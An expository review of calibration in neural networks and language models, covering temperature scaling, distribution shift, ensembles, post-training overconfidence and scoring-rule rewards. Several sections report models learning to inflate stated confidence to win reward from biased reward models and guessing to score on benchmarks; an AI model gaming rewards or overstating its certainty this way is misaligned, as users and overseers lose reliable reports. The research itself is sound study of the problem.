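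One remedy keeps a copy of the network from early in training and penalises the final network for departing from what the copy learned. This cut a convolutional network's expected calibration error (ECE) on ten categories of photographs from 3.4 points to 0.5, with no loss of accuracy. Much more calibration error remained under distribution shift. After fine-tuning on easy science questions, the language model Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 12.5 points on commonsense questions with the remedy and 25.4 without it.

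### What temperature scaling can and cannot repair

Temperature scaling shrinks the inflated scores after training by dividing them all by one number, the temperature. Suppose a network chooses between two answers and the gap between its two scores is always 5, which gives a confidence of 99.3%. If it is right on 90% of the labelled examples held back from training, the gap should be ln 9, or about 2.2, which softmax turns into 90% confidence. The best temperature is therefore 5 / 2.2, or about 2.3.

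Guo and colleagues chose the temperature by minimising the cross-entropy loss on the held-back examples, which takes a fraction of a second. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3. A more flexible method, with a separate parameter for every pair of categories, raised the ECE to 25.5 points because it overfitted the 5,000 held-back images. Another method allowed a different factor for each category, but the fitted factors were nearly identical. Most of the miscalibration therefore seems to have come from scores that were all too large by about the same factor, which a single temperature can correct.

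The same example shows why the correction can fail after a shift. Suppose the inputs change so that the network is right only 70% of the time, but the gap between its scores is still 5. With a temperature of 2.3, it still reports 90% confidence, which is 20 percentage points too high. A temperature of 5.9 would lower its confidence to 70%, but finding that value requires knowing the new accuracy, and measuring accuracy normally requires labels from the new conditions.

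### Confidence far from the training data

A second cause of overconfidence is the shape of the functions that many networks compute. A ReLU, one of the most common building blocks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a classifier built from ReLUs becomes almost certain of some answer if its input moves far enough in almost any direction.

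1. For a given input, some ReLUs are on and the others output zero. As long as this pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so its scores are a linear function of the input.
2. There are finitely many such patterns. They divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and the network is linear within each one.
3. Multiply an input x by a steadily growing factor α, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it. After some distance it must stay in the same region for good.
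4. In that last region, the score of answer k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are constants. The answer with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of the others by an amount that grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two answers have the same vₖ in any region. Hein and colleagues expect practically every trained network to meet this condition.

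For two answers, suppose the gap between the scores is 0.5 times the distance from the training data:

| Distance | Gap between scores | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

The network had no training data at a distance of 20 to justify this certainty and has only extended a straight line. Temperature scaling does not help, because a temperature of 2 halves every gap between logits, so confidence reaches 99.995% at a distance of 40 instead.

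Some other classifiers become less confident far from their training data. A radial basis function network computes its scores from functions that peak at the training examples and fall towards zero with distance. When an input is far from all the examples, the scores become equal and the confidence falls to an even split between the answers.

### How much the theorem explains

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are limited to a fixed range and so can't be scaled up indefinitely. To see what happens in practice, they scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed ranged from 1.5 to 28, depending on the dataset. After they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence.

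Natural images gave less extreme results. One network was trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset to recognize ten categories of animals and vehicles. Its mean confidence was 94.9% on new images of those categories, 80.0% on house numbers and 76.4% on photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different categories. None of the ten categories was correct for the last two groups, so its confidence should have fallen much further, toward the 10% of an even split.

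Hein and colleagues then trained networks to assign equal probability to every class when shown noise, including the variants of each noise image that produced the highest confidence they could find. Confidence fell to 26.3% on house numbers but stayed at 76.4% on the CIFAR-100 photographs. Training on noise did not make the networks unsure about photographs that resembled their training data but showed other kinds of objects.

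Most practical shifts stay close to the training data, as with a blurred photograph or a patient at another hospital. A network's function can bend many times in this region. The theorem describes only the limit at great distances, so it is little help in predicting how confident a network will be on images from a slightly worse camera.

The theorem does not apply to some newer designs. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, note that layer normalization, which transformers use, keeps the scores bounded however large the input is. Batch normalization does not, because it uses a fixed scale computed from the training data. Networks with bounded scores can still be overconfident. If the scores of two classes can differ by up to 10, for example, confidence can reach 99.995%.

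For networks without such a bound, Rashid and colleagues add an extra answer that means "none of these". Its score grows with the square of the network's internal features, while the other scores grow only in proportion to them, so the extra answer has the highest score on inputs very far from the training data. To recognise unfamiliar inputs closer to that data, the network also has to train on examples that belong to none of its categories.

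### Features that lose their link to the answer

A network can be badly overconfident even when everything in the input is familiar. Suppose a calibrated classifier has been trained on equal numbers of cows and horses to tell them apart. In one picture, the animal's outline favours "cow" by 4 to 1, and the background is grass, which was nine times as common behind cows as behind horses in the training data. If outline and background are independent for each animal, the odds multiply to 36 to 1, and 97% confidence in "cow" is justified.

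On a farm where cows and horses graze in the same field, the grass doesn't help tell them apart. If an animal's outline favours "cow" by 4 to 1, the correct probability of "cow" is 80%, but the classifier still counts the grass as 9 to 1 evidence for "cow" and reports 97%. If the outline favours "horse" by 4 to 1, the classifier's odds for "cow" are 9 to 4, so it answers "cow" with 69% confidence when the true probability is 20%.

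The grass is still familiar, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs would not flag it. Importance weighting can't correct the error either, because p(y | x) has changed. The roadside detector that had learned a game engine's texture failed for a similar reason.

Graph networks classify the members of a network, such as users or documents, using the average features of each member's neighbours. This helps when linked members tend to belong to the same class. With two classes, the signal in the average is proportional to 2h − 1, where h is the share of links that join members of the same class. At h = 0.5, the signal disappears because a neighbour is equally likely to come from either class.

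Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, analysed a simple linear network that is calibrated on an old graph and then used on a new one. If t is the gap between its two scores, its confidence is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). Its accuracy at that confidence is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵏᵗ), where

k = (2h_new − 1)(1 + 4h_old(1 − h_old)ρ) / [(2h_old − 1)(1 + 4h_new(1 − h_new)ρ)]

and ρ measures how clearly the features separate the classes compared with the noise in them. The network is overconfident when k is below 1 and underconfident when it is above 1.

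Suppose ρ = 1 and the old graph has h = 0.8. If h falls to 0.6, k is 0.28, and answers given with 90% confidence are right only 65% of the time. If h rises to 0.9, k is 1.6, and the same answers are right 97% of the time. The rise makes the network underconfident because its weights are set for less reliable neighbours.

Image classifiers are typically overconfident, but earlier studies that Bahi reviews found that graph networks are often underconfident before any shift. Noise in the features can make them overconfident instead. On roman-empire, one of Bahi's five real graphs, mean confidence started 7 points below accuracy and ended 57 points above it as the noise increased.

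When Bahi added noise, a temperature fitted on the old data lowered ECE on the other four graphs, in one case from 12.3 points to 7.2, but raised it on roman-empire from 14.5 points to 20.6. This is probably because the network was underconfident on roman-empire before the noise. The fitted temperature would therefore have raised its confidence, when the noise had lowered its accuracy.

When Bahi used labels from the noisy data to choose a single temperature, ECE fell to 2.4 points or less on all five graphs. Bahi also tried to choose the temperature without labels, by estimating accuracy on the noisy data from the network's own outputs. On a graph of product ratings, this method estimated 81% when the true accuracy was 38%, and ECE rose from 8.5 points to 43.2.

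### The 2019 comparison of uncertainty methods

By 2019 researchers had proposed many ways to make a network's confidence better match its accuracy, but nobody had compared them on a large scale under distribution shift. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared them on images, text, online advertising records and DNA.

The first image tests used handwritten digits that were rotated or moved sideways. Later ones used images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with 16 types of damage, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. In the text test, a network trained on ten newsgroup topics received posts on ten other topics and sentences from an unrelated collection. The DNA test mixed ten familiar classes of bacteria with 60 unfamiliar ones.

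The advertising data contained 37 million examples, and the network had to predict whether someone would click on an ad. To create a shift, Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the category codes in each record with random ones. Codes that had helped predict clicks then appeared in records they had nothing to do with.

They compared an ordinary network with several alternatives. One was temperature scaling, fitted on undamaged data. Another was dropout, which averages many predictions, each made with random units switched off. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from separate networks, here ten, trained from different random starting weights. Variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages predictions over samples from that range. They also tried versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they apply the method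 only to the last layer.

All the methods became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew. For four of them, the table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE across the shifted test sets, in percentage points.

| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advertising, median | Advertising, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
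| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly corrupted photographs, but its error grew quickly as the corruption increased. A temperature that suits clean images can't suit every intensity of blur, for the reason given in the example above. Temperature scaling was still better than no correction on corrupted photographs, but it was worse on the advertising data.

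The usual explanation for the ensembles' advantage is that their networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose ten networks are each 95% confident in a choice between cat and dog. On a clear photograph of a cat, all ten agree, and the average is 95%. On a blurred one, six answer "cat" and four answer "dog", so the average for "cat" is 59%. Each network is as overconfident as before, but the ensemble is less confident on the unfamiliar input. Temperature scaling would have lowered each network's confidence by the same amount on both photographs.

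An ensemble of ten networks also has ten times as many weights as one network, which might have explained the result. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by doubling the number of filters in single networks, and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong corruption. Five networks were enough for most of the ensemble's gain, and using up to 50 helped a little more. An ensemble of five still takes five times the computation and storage of one network.

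On the advertising data, the ensembles were the best at ranking likely clicks for most levels of shift, but their ECE was no lower than an ordinary network's. One possible reason is that all ten networks had learned the same meanings for the same codes. If they share a broken feature, their predictions agree even when wrong.

Variational inference did best on the altered digits, despite having the lowest accuracy on normal ones. However, Ovadia and colleagues struggled to make it work on larger problems. The last-layer methods, which take little compute, gave more confident wrong answers on newsgroup posts than the ordinary network did. The ensembles again did best on DNA, but fewer than 65% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were right.

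### Has large-scale pretraining removed the problem?

The image networks of 2019 were small by later standards, and the ones in that comparison were trained only on the dataset at hand. Later models are first trained on a very large collection of images, called pretraining, and then adapted to a particular task. If that collection includes most kinds of image, few inputs should be unfamiliar.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) gave this view some support in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families. The best recent models, including vision transformers, were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks, and their calibration worsened more slowly as image corruption increased. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on normal images, as Guo and colleagues had found, but better calibrated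 on shifted ones.

However, pretraining data did not account for the improvement. Minderer and colleagues took one family of convolutional networks and increased the pretraining set from 1.3 million images to 12.8 million and then 300 million. Accuracy rose, but ECE after temperature scaling did not fall steadily. It was 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points for one model, and 2.7, 3.1 and 2.4 for a larger one. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but worse calibrated. They suspect that architecture matters more. These measurements used ordinary test images, so they do not show what more pretraining does under shift.

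Results on satellite and aerial images are less encouraging. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared eight encoders pretrained on such images, seven pretrained on everyday photographs and one random baseline. They left the encoders, which turn images into lists of features, unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier on top of each, as people commonly do with these models. On clean images, both pretrained groups were about 84% accurate, with an ECE below 4 points.

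They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur. At the third of five levels of cloud, accuracy averaged over all 16 encoders fell to 34%. The ECE of the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images rose to 40.0 points, and was 40.3 after temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images. For the encoders pretrained on everyday photographs, ECE was 24.1 before scaling and 25.1 after. The classifiers had been almost calibrated on clean images, so a temperature fitted on those images made little difference to their confidence on cloudy ones.

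Minderer and colleagues found that the architectures with the best calibration on normal images also tended to have the best calibration under shift. Lehmann and colleagues found almost no such relation when they ranked encoders by ECE on clean images and under the third level of cloud. The rank correlation was only 0.07, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. They also cite Tao and colleagues, who found that accuracy and calibration were linked mainly among high-performing models and that the link did not carry over between datasets.

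Ensembles helped only partly, and for one encoder they made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. Unlike full deep ensembles, each consisted of five linear classifiers on the same encoder, so all five received identical features and could differ only in how they weighted them. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

The features may partly explain the overconfidence. When clouds, noise or blur degraded the images, features from encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images changed less than those from encoders pretrained on photographs, although the classifiers lost just as much accuracy. If the features hardly change, the classifier's confidence stays nearly the same. Lehmann and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because one encoder with similarly stable features was the least overconfident of all.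 The encoders pretrained on photographs may also have benefited from deliberate blurring and recolouring of their training images.

The corruption was artificial, and nobody has yet repeated the test with fully retrained encoders. Still, the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that pretraining has solved the problem in general. The errors were also hard to filter out by confidence. On clean images, removing the least confident 10% of answers made the rest more accurate. As the corruption grew, that gain shrank towards zero, and for a few encoders the remaining answers became slightly less accurate than the full set.

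## How language models become overconfident after pretraining, 2020 to 2026

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested three strong text generators of the time, T5, BART and GPT-2, on question answering. It found that they were badly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assigned to their answers did not match how often those answers were right.

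Two years later, calibration results were better. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. The probability it assigned to the word "True", known as P(True), was a promising guide to accuracy. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. These predictions partly generalized to new tasks but were poorly calibrated on them.

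Language models now go through two stages of training. Pretraining produces a base model, which only predicts text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, first with example conversations and then with rewards for good answers. Most of the overconfidence in today's assistants seems to come from post-training.

### Why next-token prediction rewards calibration

Pretraining uses the same cross-entropy loss as image classifiers, with the token that actually came next as the right answer. Suppose that, in some kind of sentence, the model gives its favourite token a probability of 70%, but that token comes next only 60% of the time. If there is one alternative, the average loss is

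−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to its minimum of 0.673. Whenever a model can learn to correct a miscalibration, doing so lowers the loss.

Image classifiers nevertheless become overconfident, likely because their training repeats the same data more often. An image classifier may train on the same pictures hundreds of times, until it makes hardly any mistakes that would limit its confidence. A base model trains on most of its text only once or a few times, so its training loss stays close to its loss on new text.

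This argument covers single tokens, but users care about whole answers, and the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group as the model's answer and that group's share of the 50 as its confidence. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when its loss can't be lowered by a certain kind of adjustment, such as making every wording of the favoured answer less likely where the confidence is 70%.

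A model writes one token at a time, so it can make such an adjustment only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues assumed that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy to learn. They did not prove this, but they could test its predictions.

More than 650 experiments tested models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest. Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were underconfident. A model cannot easily predict its final answer before working through a problem, so the theory does not guarantee calibration in this case. The most common answer across 50 attempts at a problem was almost always right, but many of the attempts were wrong. If 30 attempts agree and the other 20 give various other answers,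 the confidence is 60% even though the most common answer is almost certainly correct.

A well-calibrated model can still make errors. Suppose a base model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. It is calibrated because it gives each date a probability of 0.27%, and each is correct that often. But if it has to write a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) generalised this into a lower bound on the errors of base models. For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20%, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training text contains no mistakes.

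### What post-training changes

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. People normally use post-trained models in a chat format, which marks the text as turns by a user and an assistant. To separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, the researchers tested each post-trained model with and without the format. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities, in percentage points.

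| | Base model | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Post-training raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with post-training and another 1.1 with the chat format, so the increase in ECE was not caused by more mistakes. In each of the three families, the larger model ended up better calibrated than the smaller one.

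Post-training combines several methods, some of which harm calibration more than others. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were both fairly well calibrated, but a third version, also trained on pairs of better and worse answers, was much less so. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same logarithmic loss as pretraining, so it still rewards calibration, while preference training and reinforcement learning use other objectives.

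A small calculation shows why rewards can push probabilities to extremes. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right otherwise, and the model earns 1 point for a right answer. If it gives A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)

If the model gives answer A with probability q = 0.6, the calibrated value, it earns 0.52 points on average. At q = 1 it earns 0.60, so training pushes it to give answer A every time. Its token probabilities then show 100% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time.

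Base models are well calibrated in the probabilities they assign, but not in the confidence they express in words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, and the base models' ECE was between 17 and 52 points. After post-training, in the chat format, it was between 41 and 71. These figures are so high partly because the researchers asked about each of the four options for every question. Only one in four is right, so a model that gives 90% every time has an ECE of 65 points.

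### Confidence in a model's own answers

The chat format also let Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues test whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who gave it. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn, and then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct.

Confidence in an answer was higher when it appeared in the assistant's turn, as the model's own, than when it appeared in the user's turn. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". Since exactly one of the four options is right, confidence in them should add up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn, depending on how the researchers asked.

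Assistants also tend to agree with users, which would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest a kind of circular inference, in which the model treats an answer's presence in its own turn as evidence for that answer, because it normally gives answers to which it has assigned a high probability. In this experiment, an answer's presence there was not evidence for it, because the researchers had put all four options in the model's turn.

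The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and open questions, and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, where the difference was 8 to 22 points. The difference varied widely between models. With the percentage prompts, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 in Llama 3.1 70B. Those prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other.

The finding suggests that overconfidence can be reduced without retraining by copying the model's answer into a user's message before asking for its confidence. On MMLU, this lowered the average ECE by 10 to 26 points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence.

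### Reward models that favour confident wording

One proposed cause of overconfidence is the way developers turn human preferences into rewards. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how stated confidence affects the rewards that reward models give. The researchers took pairs of preferred and rejected answers and added random confidence scores, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The reward models consistently gave the same answer a higher reward when it had a high confidence score than when it had a low one, even if it was a rejected answer. When the rejected answer had the high score and the preferred answer had the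 low one, the reward models chose the rejected answer far more often than before.

When a reward model favors high stated confidence, a language model can get more reward by raising its stated confidence than by improving its answer. Consistent with this, Leng and colleagues found in two pairs of models that stated confidence scores covered a wide range before preference training and clustered near the top afterwards.

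The source of the bias is less clear. The usual preference data rarely include numerical confidence, so human raters are unlikely to have rewarded the numbers directly. Raters may prefer confident prose, and the reward model may extend that preference to numbers.

One of the remedies that Leng and colleagues propose scores the answer without its stated confidence, then adjusts the reward:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

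Here r is the reward for the answer alone, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards and s is the stated confidence. If the average is 1, a good answer with r = 2 earns 2.8 at 90% confidence and 1.2 at 10%. A poor answer with r = 0 earns −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%. High confidence now increases the total reward only when the answer is better than average.

The other remedy retrains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on preferred answers, and the reverse on rejected ones. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, it lowered ECE by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Both remedies are easy to apply because they don't require an answer key, but they tie confidence to what raters are likely to prefer, so training can still reward high confidence in a fluent falsehood.

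### Grading that makes guessing pay

Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better even when the guess is unlikely to be right. Developers compete on these benchmarks, and this competition favours models that guess.

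They propose that tests deduct points for errors and announce the penalty in advance. With a penalty of 3, a guess earns on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only if p is above 75%. In general, a penalty of t / (1 − t) makes it worth answering only above a confidence of t.

Suppose a model taking a 100-question test has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 25% chance on each of the other 40. If it answers everything, it gets 67 right and 33 wrong on average. If it skips the 40 hard questions, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong on average. With one point for each right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, answering everything scores higher, 67 to 57. If each wrong answer loses three points, answering everything scores −32 and skipping the hard questions scores 48.

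The argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it does not by itself explain why their stated confidence is too high. A model could guess and add that it is only 25% sure, and right-or-wrong scoring would give it the same score as if it had guessed without saying so.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens to a model's stated confidence when no reward depends on it. The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence fell from 53 points to 37.

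The model's ECE fell only because more of its answers were right, not because it became better at judging them. After training, its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance, and its Brier score of 0.37 equalled its error rate. A model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer would get the same scores. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, and ECE rose from 40 points to 46.

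### Confidence that responds too weakly to difficulty

Post-training does not simply inflate confidence, because models are not overconfident on every test. The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by 9 points on average, but ten of them were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where the models did very well. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%, and when judging supplied answers, about half of which were fabricated.

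Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. Difficulty changes accuracy directly, but it changes confidence only to the extent that the person or model detects it.

Their questions about a person's age at death give a rough measure of how weak the response is. Between the hardest, with a margin of 1 year, and the easiest, with a margin of 20, the true probability of success rose by 82 points but mean confidence by only 46. Confidence therefore moved by about 0.56 points for each point of accuracy. A straight line through the two results is

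confidence = 28.8% + 0.56 × accuracy

On this line, confidence equals accuracy at about 66%. The models would be overconfident on harder questions and underconfident on easier ones, so whether they appear overconfident on average across many tests depends partly on how hard the tests are.

Part of the effect can be an artefact of how researchers sort the questions. If they sort by how well a model did, the "hard" group will include some questions on which it did badly by chance, and its confidence on that group will look too high. The lifespan questions avoid this problem because life tables, not the models' scores, determine their difficulty.

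Reasoning models were much better calibrated on these questions than ordinary chat models, although the two groups' guesses were almost equally good. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models, and expected calibration error (ECE) was 3.7 points for reasoning models and 15.0 for chat models. The chat models' confidence values were also coarser, and 91% of them were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

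The hard-easy effect accounts for only some of the overconfidence on unfamiliar topics. In the lifespan test, a margin of 1 year is obviously harder to hit than a margin of 20, but a question about an obscure topic may look just like an easy one. Michael and colleagues make a similar point about "unknown unknowns", relevant facts that a model lacks without any sign that they are missing. Overconfidence can also differ at the same accuracy. The image classifiers that Su and colleagues tested lost less confidence on unfamiliar subtypes than on degraded pictures that were equally hard for them.

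### Frontier models in late 2026

Newer models are better calibrated on some tasks, but results vary widely. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* asked models to name the writers of stories, papers, Reddit comments and peer reviews. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* had AI agents answer questions with the evidence either in plain view or buried. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* asked models to tell real faces from generated ones. The table gives mean stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so negative figures mean underconfidence.

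| Task | Model | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38 |
| Naming an author | Gemini 4 Carbon | 6.3 |
| Naming an author | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.0 |
| Naming an author | Claude Fable 5.2 | −9.5 |
| Questions, evidence in view | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Questions, evidence in view | Claude Fable 5 | 2.3 |
| Questions, evidence buried | Claude Fable 5 | 7.7 |
| Detecting generated portraits | Llama 4 Maverick | 29 |
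| Detecting generated portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1 |
| Detecting generated portraits | Claude Fable 5 | −5.7 |

The hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence on hard tasks, but not every language model shows it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested models on naming the author of a single text, which is very hard. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident, with 43% confidence and 5% accuracy. Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident, with 17.5% confidence and 27.0% accuracy, and just 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence.

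Calibration depends heavily on the task, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on average when detecting AI-generated portraits, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it put almost every answer in the top confidence band, at about 98%, but was right about 82% of the time.

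Claude Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale in the same test, but when the evidence was buried, its mean confidence still fell by less than 4 points while its accuracy fell by about 9.

Language models can now state their confidence very accurately on familiar material. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Expected calibration error was 4.8 and 2.9 points, respectively, and AUROC was 0.94 and 0.96. With the answers held fixed, rewording the request for confidence moved the stated confidence across an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of answers, which matters if a program uses that threshold to decide which answers to check.

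Meyer and colleagues also tried using agreement between repeated answers to measure confidence, but it worked less well. Asking again helps little when the error comes from what the model has learned, and DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors unchanged in three further attempts.

Marking errors can distort studies of overconfidence across the field, because a correct answer marked wrong looks the same as overconfidence. One check of an answer key found that, of DeepSeek Flash's 14 apparent errors on the original 100 questions, four were correct answers that automatic marking had rejected, and one concerned a disputed fact. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same was true of four out of 12. As models make fewer real mistakes, these false errors become a larger share of the total.

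Language models are now sometimes used on questions with no known answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the remaining 87. Its forecasts separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.714, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

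### Training confidence with scoring rules

If ordinary rewards ignore stated confidence, the obvious remedy is to reward it. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q after each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = y − (q − y)²

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states its confidence as q. The expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². With p = 0.6, a model receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it claims certainty. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

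Not every scoring rule has both properties. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, a model could still benefit from doing this even if the rule also rewarded accuracy. If its best answer had a 50% chance of being correct, giving that answer with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

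On HotpotQA, the new reward reduced ECE to 3 points, from 37 with ordinary reinforcement learning, and accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1%. On the six other question sets, ECE was 21 points, compared with 46 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 40 for the base model. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on those sets only to 39, so most of the gain came from the reward. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error is often high, and that the model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

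Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, had a model state its confidence both before and after reasoning, because it has different information at each point. If 6 of 8 attempts at a problem succeed, the target for the confidence stated before reasoning is 75% in all eight attempts, and the target afterwards is 100% in the six successes and 0% in the two failures.

They trained two models on mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested them on graduate-level science (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts chosen to be hard for earlier models (SimpleQA). The table gives the ECE, in percentage points, of the larger model, which has 30 billion parameters. The last column gives its accuracy after training with CALIBER.

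| | Ordinary reward | Brier reward | CALIBER | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 82% |
| GPQA | 40.0 | 13.0 | 2.5 | 58% |
| TriviaQA | 41.8 | 14.4 | 11.1 | 57% |
| SimpleQA | 94.2 | 43.7 | 39.9 | 5% |

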